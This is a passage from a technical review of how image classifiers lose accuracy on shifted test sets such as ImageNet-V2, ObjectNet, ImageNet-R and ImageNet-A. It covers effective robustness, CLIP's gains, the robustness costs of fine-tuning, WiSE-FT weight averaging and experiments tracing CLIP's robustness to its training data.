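| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp, the best model in the comparison without extra training images | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The five people's accuracy changed by at most one point between the two sets, while the models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. The contrast is clearest on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where people don't have to tell 118 breeds of dog apart. On these classes, one labeller scored 99.1% on the old images and 99.8% on the new ones, while the FixRes model fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

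Five expert labellers are a small sample, and three of them had reviewed the evaluation photographs months earlier. But the two who had never seen them were just as steady, losing 0.9 and 0.7 points. With 1,000 photographs per set, each score has a margin of error of one to three points, so the models' losses are too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

These results fit those of Engstrom and colleagues if the photographs that crowd workers disagreed about are unusual or need a second look. Someone who knows the classes and takes half a minute can still label these photographs correctly, but the models often can't. The noisy votes therefore explain why ImageNet-V2 contains more of them, but not why models do worse on them than people do. Every model in the comparison was brittle by the standard set out earlier, that a model should lose no more accuracy than people do.

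FixRes is the model most relevant to scaling. Like the Instagram system of 2018, it was first trained to predict hashtags, using nearly a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains. Its accuracy fell by 5.9 points between the two test sets, while AdvProp's fell by 5.3 without any of those images. The extra data came with higher accuracy on both sets but did not visibly narrow the gap between them. For hashtag-trained models, this supports the pessimists.

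Two later papers focus more on the labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of ImageNet-V2 photographs have two valid labels and another 24.03% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that such photographs are more common in ImageNet-V2 than in ImageNet, and that a substantial part of the drop comes from correct answers being marked wrong. This is plausible, but Shankar and colleagues counted every valid label as correct and still found a drop of 5 to 8 points. The explanation also probably overlaps with the one based on noisy votes, since workers may hesitate over a photograph because it shows several things. The shares of the drop attributed to each explanation therefore can't be added together.

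### ObjectNet

ImageNet-V2 tests very small changes, and its photographs, like ImageNet's, tend to show objects as a catalogue would. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead had people take new photographs to instructions.

To build ObjectNet, researchers paid 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object they owned from a short list of names, without example pictures that might suggest what a typical one looks like. An app then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations of the object, and one of three camera positions (from above, at 45 degrees, or from the side). An animated box on the phone showed how to turn the object, and workers matched the pose to within about 20 degrees. Because the app chose the settings at random, a model couldn't rely on kettles being upright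 or in kitchens.

The workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. About 23% of the originals were pictures of a screen showing the object, and the team threw these out partly because models classify them very easily. The remaining photographs are in some ways easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually near the centre and rarely hidden behind anything. The dataset has no training set, and its licence forbids using it to adjust a model. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide so that anyone can check whether it has leaked into a training set.

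The main test uses only the 113 ObjectNet classes that correspond to ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues ran six ImageNet-trained networks on them, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). Each scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. ResNet-152 named 29% of the objects correctly. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap showed no sign of closing, and Katz, a co-author, based his remark about diminishing returns on this work. However, all six networks were trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, so the steady gap is evidence about better network designs and doesn't test what more varied data would do.

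In a preliminary check, seven people identified about 95% of the objects. They failed mainly on unusual examples and on views that hide an object's shape. The paper gives few details of the test, but no plausible correction would lower human accuracy to near 29%.

### How much of the drop comes from pose and background

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the room, rotation and camera position, which they randomised. For each class, they ranked the rooms, rotations and camera positions from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the ranked scores across classes. They reasoned that these scores would be nearly level if the settings did not affect the model's accuracy. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera positions.

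That reasoning has a similar flaw to Objaverse's test of viewpoints, where the best of twelve tries beats a single try by luck. A typical class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. Even if rooms made no difference, a model that is right about 29% of the time would by chance score more than 10 points higher in the best of four rooms than in the worst. The true effect of the room could therefore be much smaller than 15 points. The same problem affects the claim that accuracy returns nearly to ImageNet levels on photographs from the best settings. Choosing the best settings on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove the bias.

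In a separate experiment, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their own licence so that they could train on ObjectNet. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. On the shared classes, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 ObjectNet photographs per class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64, which was half the dataset. They call this a small gain, because 8 photographs per class had added about 37 points on eleven other datasets. Still, a rise of 21 points from a few thousand photographs is not trivial. Because the rest of the network stayed frozen, the experiment didn't test whether a network that had seen many rotated objects from the start would have learned better features.

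Ali Borji, a computer vision researcher, questioned testing classifiers on whole photographs, which often show other things besides the labelled object. A classifier that names the lamp beside a banana is marked wrong. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), he drew a box around each object and gave six networks only what was inside. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

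Borji had used his own testing code because the ObjectNet team's wasn't available to him. In the later version of the paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he also compared his results on boxed objects with the ObjectNet team's published scores. By that comparison, boxing the object recovered only 10 to 15 points. By either measure, the networks remained well below their ImageNet accuracy, and he concluded that ObjectNet was still a hard test.

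Taken at face value, his result implies that perhaps a quarter to a half of the drop comes from surroundings, other objects and the small size of the target, and the rest from pose, viewpoint and unusual specimens. This split is rough, because cropping enlarges the object as well as removing its background, and because ImageNet scores might also rise with cropping, which would make the gap wider in a fair comparison. People could recognise the objects in the uncropped photographs, so the part of the drop that cropping recovers is still a weakness of the models, although a different one from failing to recognise an object on its side.

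### Reading a cause or a forecast from a gap

Both test sets established that a gap exists, once people had been tested on the same photographs. Finding the cause is harder because the new photographs differ from the old in many ways at once. ObjectNet deliberately changed pose, room and viewpoint, but it also introduced phone cameras, indoor lighting and photographers who were paid to take pictures rather than choosing ones to share. Separating these factors would take pairs of photographs that differ in only one respect, such as the same kettle on the same counter, first upright and then on its side.

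Forecasting from an accuracy gap is riskier still. The straight line fitted to the ImageNet-V2 results predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on the original test set would score about 85% on ImageNet-V2, and that a perfect model would lose 9 points. If the new photographs are instead harder by a constant 0.34 on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, as they were for ResNet-152, the 95% model would score about 90%, and the gap would shrink to zero as accuracy approached 100%. The best models of 2019 reached 83% on the original test set, where the two predictions are within a point or two of each other.

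Both forecasts also depend on future models resembling past ones, and nearly all the models they were based on had been trained only on ImageNet. Models trained on other data may not follow the same trend. By 2025, the networks in the DINOv3 experiments scored above 70% on ObjectNet.

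## Comparisons across hundreds of models, before and after CLIP

The ObjectNet test compared six networks, all trained on the same photographs. In a much broader comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 ImageNet classifiers through 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The collection included 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special effort to make them robust, 86 models designed to be robust, and 30 trained on far more data. About half a year later, CLIP did much better on several of the same tests than these results had suggested it would.

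### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Taori and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. Ranking models by shifted accuracy alone would mostly reward general skill. For example, if one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, and another scores 90% and 76%, the second would rank higher even though it loses 14 points and the first loses 5.

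To set that expectation, they plotted each standard model as a point, with original accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. The points lie close to a curve, which becomes nearly straight if both accuracies are put on the logit scale,

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This scale stretches the range near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20, but going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, because it halves the errors.

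The difficulty model of Recht and colleagues suggests why the points line up. In that model, harder photographs lower every classifier's accuracy by the same amount on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, which has almost the same shape as the logit scale, so the points form a straight line below the diagonal and parallel to it. This is only a rough explanation, and Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because it gave the best fit. The line accounts for practically all the variation between standard models on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and most of it on ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$).

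Write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with original accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual shifted accuracy and that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

Two models from the ImageNet-V2 experiment are enough for a worked example. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.2%. The line through these two points is

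$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta) = 0.91\,\operatorname{logit}(x) - 0.48 .$$

The baseline fit predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will score 64.1% on ImageNet-V2. If the model scored 70.1% instead, its effective robustness would be 6 points.

Positive effective robustness doesn't always make a technique useful, because the technique can lower both accuracies and still leave a model above the line. Taori and colleagues saw this when they tested models on sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person, counting each model's worst answer in a set. On one of the two video datasets, models with adversarial training were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. They call this second comparison relative robustness and argue that a worthwhile technique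 has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

### Most attempts at robustness stayed on the line

On the new photographs of ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, most of the techniques designed to improve robustness had little effect. AugMix, for example, trains a network on blends of distorted copies of each picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way was half a point below the line on ImageNet-V2, practically the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random styles, to make it rely less on texture. It was 1.4 points above the line, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 60.2%. A version that also trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and finished its training on them, was on the line.

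Robustness to computed distortions hardly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to blur, noise, simulated weather and similar corruptions. For small, deliberately chosen changes, the correlation was −0.05. One network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 points for an ordinary network, but it lost 18 points on the video frames, nearly as many as the ordinary network's 19.

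Drawings and other renditions were an exception. ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. On it, a network trained with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by running them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, was 11.2 points above the line. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line, and 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than the same kind of model without that training. So training on distortions can help with a natural shift, but a technique that helps with paintings may not help with objects photographed from odd angles.

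### Extra data, with exceptions

Most of the models that were more accurate than ResNet-50 and clearly above the line had trained on much more data. The effect was small on ImageNet-V2, and some models trained with a lot of extra data showed no effect.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | none | 79.3% | −0.3 points |
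| ResNeXt-101, same size | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | +1.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, six times wider | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.4% | +1.3 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million images from JFT, a Google collection | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million images from JFT | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| Big Transfer, version "M" | the full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 85.2% | −0.3 |

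The first three rows separate the effect of data from that of model size. Training on Instagram photographs moved a network of the same size almost 2 points upwards relative to the line. Making the network much wider then raised its accuracy on both test sets but did not move it further above the line. If this holds generally, larger models make fewer mistakes on shifted photographs because they make fewer mistakes everywhere, and changing the relation between the two scores requires a different kind of data.

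The number of images doesn't explain the pattern either. Noisy Student and the ResNet-101 both used JFT, but only Noisy Student benefited. The ResNet-152 did better than the Instagram models, though it used a small fraction of their images. These differences are a point or two, about as large as the sampling error on ImageNet-V2's 10,000 photographs, so the ranking among the successful models isn't reliable.

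Taori and colleagues also trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet's photographs, and in a separate test on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed, but every network stayed on the line. Within this range, adding more photographs of the same kind raised both scores together without making the models more robust than their accuracy predicted. This supports the weakest of the pessimistic claims, although all the training sets were smaller than ImageNet itself and larger sets of similar photographs might have a different effect.

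The researchers drew the stronger conclusion that robustness on real images "will likely require new algorithmic ideas", because even training on 1,000 times more data was far from closing the gap. The best case they cited was Noisy Student, which narrowed the expected drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. They also pointed to the diminishing returns of larger training sets, as Katz had done from ObjectNet. But they also called for a better understanding of how training data affects robustness, and considered the diversity of the data a possible reason for the uneven results.

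### Early signs on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

Results on harder test sets were more encouraging. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, again from 200 classes. Facebook's Instagram-trained ResNeXt reached 61.0% accuracy on it, and Noisy Student, a Google model from 2019, reached 83.7%. To build Noisy Student, Google used one network to label the 300 million JFT images, then trained a larger network on those images and ImageNet's, adding distortions to make the task harder. The largest version of Google's Big Transfer, pre-trained on the same 300 million images, reached about 80% top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet in 2020.

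The jump on ImageNet-A is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset contains only photographs that one network misclassified, which makes it especially hard for that network and similar ones. In Taori and colleagues' plot, models less accurate than ResNet-50 score about 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, the curve bends sharply upwards, and among the more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A model can therefore gain 50 points on ImageNet-A and still be no more robust than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

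The effect on ImageNet-R is larger even after this correction. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on extra data scored as much as 29.1 points above the line. However, nobody outside the companies knew how many paintings and drawings were among the Instagram and JFT images. ImageNet-R would be much less of a shift for a model trained on thousands of them than for a model trained on ImageNet alone. The gain is still useful to someone who wants a classifier that recognises drawings, but this uncertainty makes it weaker evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar images.

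### CLIP and a ResNet with the same ImageNet score

CLIP is unusually easy to compare with earlier models because its largest version has the same ImageNet accuracy as a ResNet-101. OpenAI's January 2021 announcement of the model, *CLIP*, compares their scores. CLIP classified images zero-shot, while the ResNet had trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Gain | Share of errors removed |
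|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the original photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 points | 0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | a close repeat of ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 | 16% |
| ObjectNet | household objects in odd positions | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 | 59% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 | 82% |
| ImageNet Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 | 47% |
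| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 | 76% |

On ImageNet-V2, ResNet-101 lies almost exactly on the line for standard models, so CLIP's gain of 5.8 points is a good estimate of its effective robustness there, and it agrees with the worked example above. The extra-data models of 2020 had an effective robustness of about 1 or 2 points on the same set.

The gains are very uneven, and some of the largest partly result from how the tests were built. ResNet-101 is a close relative of the network used to select the photographs in ImageNet-A, so its 2.7% reflects that selection and exaggerates CLIP's lead. CLIP's 77.1% is less affected by the selection, and is still a high score on photographs that the standard model once got wrong. ImageNet-R has 200 classes rather than 1,000, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from, so CLIP's higher score there than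 on ImageNet doesn't show that it recognizes paintings more easily than photographs. Apart from ImageNet itself, only ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch use all 1,000 classes.

ObjectNet is the most relevant test of the predictions because Katz drew his pessimism from it. People score about 95% on it, which is about 23 points above CLIP and 62 above the ResNet. CLIP closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the ResNet and people without training on ObjectNet and without any built-in model of three-dimensional objects, which Gutfreund had thought was missing. CLIP's score falls slightly, from 72.3% to 70.0%, if testers use ImageNet's names for the objects instead of ObjectNet's.

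The remaining 23-point deficit is large, so CLIP had not fixed brittleness on unusual photographs. But it had shown that the steady gap seen in ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 did not predict what other training could achieve.

Smaller versions of CLIP can be used to check the effect of model size, as the Instagram models were. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) lists two of them, with ImageNet accuracies of 63.4% and 68.3%. On ImageNet-V2 they scored 55.9% and 61.9%. Measured against the earlier two-point line, their effective robustness was 5.4 and 6.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the largest version. Larger models again scored higher on both datasets but stayed about the same distance above the line. On ImageNet-A the three models scored 31%, 50% and 77%, so model size still greatly affects how many difficult photographs a classifier gets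 right.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues concluded that the whole CLIP family was above the line mainly because its training images were more diverse. This result limits the criticism one can make of Taori and colleagues. Their call for new ideas was not simply wrong, because CLIP did use a different training method, but that method seems to have mattered mostly because it made a more varied collection of images usable.

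CLIP's advantage is largely limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with standard ones on both natural shifts and computed changes to images. CLIP was above the standard models' trend line on all the natural shifts, but it was generally no more robust than those models to the computed changes. In 2020 the pattern was the reverse, and training on distortions helped with distortions but seldom with new photographs.

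### What fine-tuning costs

CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 76.2% was well below the best of its time. An obvious way to raise it is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on labelled examples of one task. OpenAI tried a mild form, fitting only a new final classifier on top of CLIP's features. ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. OpenAI compares ordinary benchmark training to studying for an exam using only past papers. On this account, a model trained on ImageNet learns peculiarities of ImageNet that help only with ImageNet's test photographs.

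Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned all of CLIP's parameters on ImageNet and found a larger loss of robustness. The last column of the table shows the results of their remedy, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
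| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy on four of the five shifted sets. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, accuracy rose, but almost all the effective robustness disappeared. The fine-tuned CLIP scored 76.8% there, while the two-point line predicts 76.6% for a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, 86.2%.

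A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes parameters in whatever way improves the answers on ImageNet's photographs. If a change that helps with photographs spoils a feature for recognising, say, a pencil drawing of a lemon, the training does not correct the damage, because ImageNet contains few such drawings. The effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates for a smaller CLIP model, and the resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. The ImageNet score alone would not have shown which model was more robust.

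Fine-tuning usually removes only part of CLIP's effective robustness. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, examined 16 CLIP image encoders with various designs and training sets. After fine-tuning, almost all the encoders had lower but still substantial effective robustness, averaged over the five shifted sets. In many of the robust encoders, a few of the numbers in the final description of an image were several orders of magnitude larger than the average. These outliers faded after fine-tuning, and none of the non-robust models had them. It is unclear whether the outliers contribute to robustness or merely accompany it.

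### Averaging the weights

The remedy of Wortsman and colleagues is called WiSE-FT, and it is very simple. Write $\theta_0$ for the list of all the parameters of the original model and $\theta_1$ for the same list after fine-tuning. The combined model has the parameters

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 ,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.40. The result is one network of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

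Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces one that performs badly. If the two started training from different random values, their features don't correspond, and the average is no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network started from the original one and apparently stayed close enough to it that accuracy remains high all along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues observe this but don't derive it, and they say the underlying geometry is still an open problem.

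Averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models produces a model that beats both. When the two differ only in the final classifier, this is the same as averaging their class scores. They make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the images it handles well, which helps explain why the average does better. When they disagree, the fine-tuned model usually wins on ImageNet, while the original wins more often on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

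With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined model outperformed both the fine-tuned model and zero-shot CLIP on all six test sets. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, measured against the same two-point line, was about 2 points, so it kept roughly a third of CLIP's while gaining 10 points on ImageNet. The method also worked for ALIGN and BASIC, two other models trained on images and text, and for a network trained on JFT without captions. But WiSE-FT can only preserve robustness that a model acquired in its earlier training.

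### When supervised models come out ahead

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared models of nearly equal size by plain accuracy rather than by their distance above the trend line, which may not matter to a practitioner choosing between two models. The results seem to contradict OpenAI's conclusion. The supervised models beat the CLIP models on most of the robustness tests, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and CLIP was better only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

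The difference comes mostly from the starting point. The supervised models scored 85.5% on ImageNet after training on its larger version, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on the usual 1,000. The CLIP models, trained by other researchers on 400 million web images, scored 67.0% and 66.3%. OpenAI had compared two models with equal ImageNet accuracy, but in this comparison CLIP started more than 18 points behind. Its effective robustness of around 6 points on a test like ImageNet-V2 was too small to close that gap, though its far larger advantage on drawings and sketches was enough.

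The two results are compatible, because a model can have high effective robustness and still have mediocre accuracy on the same images. Vishniakov and colleagues' result shows that in 2024 a supervised model of moderate size was often the safer choice for photographs of ImageNet's classes, though they attribute its lead partly to the tests, which all use the classes it had trained on.

Their study also includes a relative measure, on which CLIP did better. It uses ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's photographs for 16 factors, such as an unusual pose or a partly hidden object. For each factor, they divided a model's error rate on photographs with that factor by its overall error rate, and CLIP's ratios were lower. However, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, a model that gets 33% of all photographs wrong can have a ratio of at most about 3, while one that gets 14.5% wrong can reach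 almost 7. Some of CLIP's advantage could therefore come from its higher overall error rate.

Effective robustness has a related weakness, because it depends on which test set counts as the original. Supervised models are trained on ImageNet, while CLIP is not. Crabbé and colleagues report that when Shi and colleagues added a second reference set in 2023, drawn from the captioned Flickr images of YFCC-15M, no model, including CLIP, stood out as significantly more robust than the others. One reading is that accuracy on a second, broader set of images already predicts how a model will do on ObjectNet or on drawings, and that CLIP seemed special only because ImageNet accuracy understated how much it had learned. The result doesn't change CLIP's score of 72.3% on ObjectNet, but it suggests that CLIP has learned more kinds of image, and it counts against the idea that CLIP has some general ability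 to cope with images unlike its training data.

### Scores since 2025

Encoders from 2025 are more accurate than CLIP on every one of these tests with comparable figures. Bolya and colleagues report that the largest Perception Encoder, used zero-shot, scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNet-V2, 88.2% on ObjectNet and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. The largest version of SigLIP 2, a Google model of the same general type, is within half a point of it on the first three. DINOv3 learned without captions, so it needs a classifier fitted on ImageNet's labels. Siméoni and colleagues report that with one it scores about 88% on ImageNet, 81% on ImageNet-V2, 79% on ObjectNet, 87% on ImageNet-A, 91% on ImageNet-R and 71% on Sketch.

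Progress is clearest on ObjectNet, where ResNet-101 was about 62 points below human accuracy, CLIP about 23, and Perception Encoder about 7. The human figure is rough, so the last gap could be a few points larger or smaller. ImageNet-A is almost no longer difficult for models of this size.

The accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2, a close repeat of ImageNet, has changed much less. Perception Encoder scores 5.2 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, compared with 6.1 points for CLIP. On the logit scale, which allows for the newer model's higher accuracy, its drop is slightly larger than CLIP's. Its effective robustness is about 4.7 points relative to the two-point line, although that line is based on models below 83% accuracy and may be slightly off for more accurate models. Perception Encoder was trained on more than thirteen times as many images as CLIP, and its image encoder is about six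 times as large. It scores roughly 10 points higher than CLIP on both test sets but is no further above the line.

Part of the remaining drop on ImageNet-V2 probably comes from photographs with several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label when they scored models, and scoring the 2025 encoders the same way would show how much of the encoders' 5-point loss remains.

Sketches remain much harder than photographs. DINOv3's score drops by about 17 points from ImageNet to Sketch, which uses the same 1,000 classes. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since a black-and-white drawing can leave out the colours that distinguish dog breeds. Estimating how much would require a human score on the same sketches.

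General multimodal models such as GPT-4o and its successors are hard to place on these plots. They answer in words, so a tester must either give them a list of up to 1,000 class names or decide which free-form answers count as correct, and either choice can change the score. Their developers mostly publish results on questions that require reasoning about an image, seldom on these five test sets. The developers also disclose little about the training data, and the test photographs have been online for years, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

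## Training experiments on why CLIP-style models are more robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the number and variety of its training images, its use of captions instead of labels, its training objective of matching images with captions (called a contrastive objective), and the phrases, or prompts, that name the classes at test time. Any of these could explain why it lost less accuracy on unusual photographs, so Fang and colleagues trained models that differed in as few of them as possible. If the number of images made the difference, the claim that more data will not help was wrong, but if the captions did, the critics who asked for new methods have a better case.

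### The number of images

Training on random samples of a single dataset changes the number of images but not the kind. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained networks on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a later repeat of that dataset. Smaller samples lowered accuracy on both, but the models stayed on the same line as models trained on the full dataset ($R^2 = 0.99$). Training longer or changing the model size also moved models only along this line. The same pattern held for satellite photographs and computer-drawn objects. Taori and colleagues had already found it on ImageNet with samples as small as a thirty-second of the dataset.

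This result implies that more ImageNet-like data would improve accuracy on new photographs but would not move a model above the two-point line, so "more data will not help" is only partly true. On the line for ImageNet-V2, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 69% on the new photographs, and a model with 90% should score about 82%. Extra ImageNet-like photographs that raised a model from 80% to 90% would therefore also remove over 40% of its errors on ImageNet-V2. But they would not give it CLIP's combination of 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNet-V2, because that point is above the line.

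Fang and colleagues use this to rule out the quantity of training data as the source of CLIP's effective robustness. The inference is reasonable but requires a long extrapolation, because the experiments only made datasets smaller and nobody has 400 million ImageNet-like photographs to test the effect of making them larger. The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift also doesn't hold for some shifts. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10's test images, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the noisy images poorly ($R^2 = 0.44$).

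### Captions, objective and prompts

Isolating the effect of captions requires training two models on the same images, one with captions and one with labels. ImageNet had no captions, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and an old release of the dataset listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to look up the title, description and tags that each photographer had written. A photograph labelled "payphone" was titled "A Phone Call at Night". The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them.

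The group trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs with their captions, as CLIP does, and another with their labels, as is usual. Both followed roughly the same line on the shifted test sets, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The group also tried starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's model, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

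The comparison is less decisive because these caption-trained models were weak. The best of those trained from scratch reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet Sketch. Trend lines for different training sets tend to meet near the accuracy of random guessing, so a benefit from language could be hard to see at such low scores. Fang and colleagues also trained CLIP on all of ImageNet with artificial captions made from the labels, such as "a photo of a kettle". That model reached 76.6% on ImageNet, almost exactly matching OpenAI's CLIP, but still behaved like an ordinary classifier under distribution shift. This is good evidence against the contrastive objective as the cause, but weaker evidence about language, because an artificial caption contains no more information than a label.

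A second experiment did the reverse, keeping varied images and removing most of the language. It used the 15 million captioned Flickr images of YFCC-15M, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They used the captions only to search for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million of the images, and then fine-tuned the network on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness.

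The remaining candidate causes also made little difference. The group tested a trained CLIP model with over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names, including prompts padded with random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the answers would have the same effect. SimCLR and other contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

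The experiments support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its mix of training images. Fang and colleagues also describe the effective mix as "more diverse", but this is an interpretation, because the collections they compared differ in many ways and they did not vary diversity by itself.

### Mixing sources from the web

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether combining several web sources produces a more robust model than any one of them, as it should if diversity were what mattered. The study used CLIP models trained on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.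 The source made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

Mixing the data sources did not combine these strengths. The group compared models trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC, on 15 million from LAION (an open collection of captioned images from web pages), and on 7.5 million from each. The mixture's trend line fell between the other two. Models trained on all 30 million pairs had twice the data but stayed on the mixture's line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

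Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem that has two classes and linear classifiers. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and $\theta_i$ the direction that separates them in test set $i$. The numbers $\rho$ and $\rho_i$ measure how clearly the classes separate in each. With $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, and a constant $\xi$ for the training algorithm, accuracy for large $n$ and $d$ is

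$$a_i = \Phi\!\left(\cos(\theta_i,\theta)\,\frac{\rho_i\,\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right).$$

Comparing two test sets cancels everything that depends on the amount of data or the algorithm:

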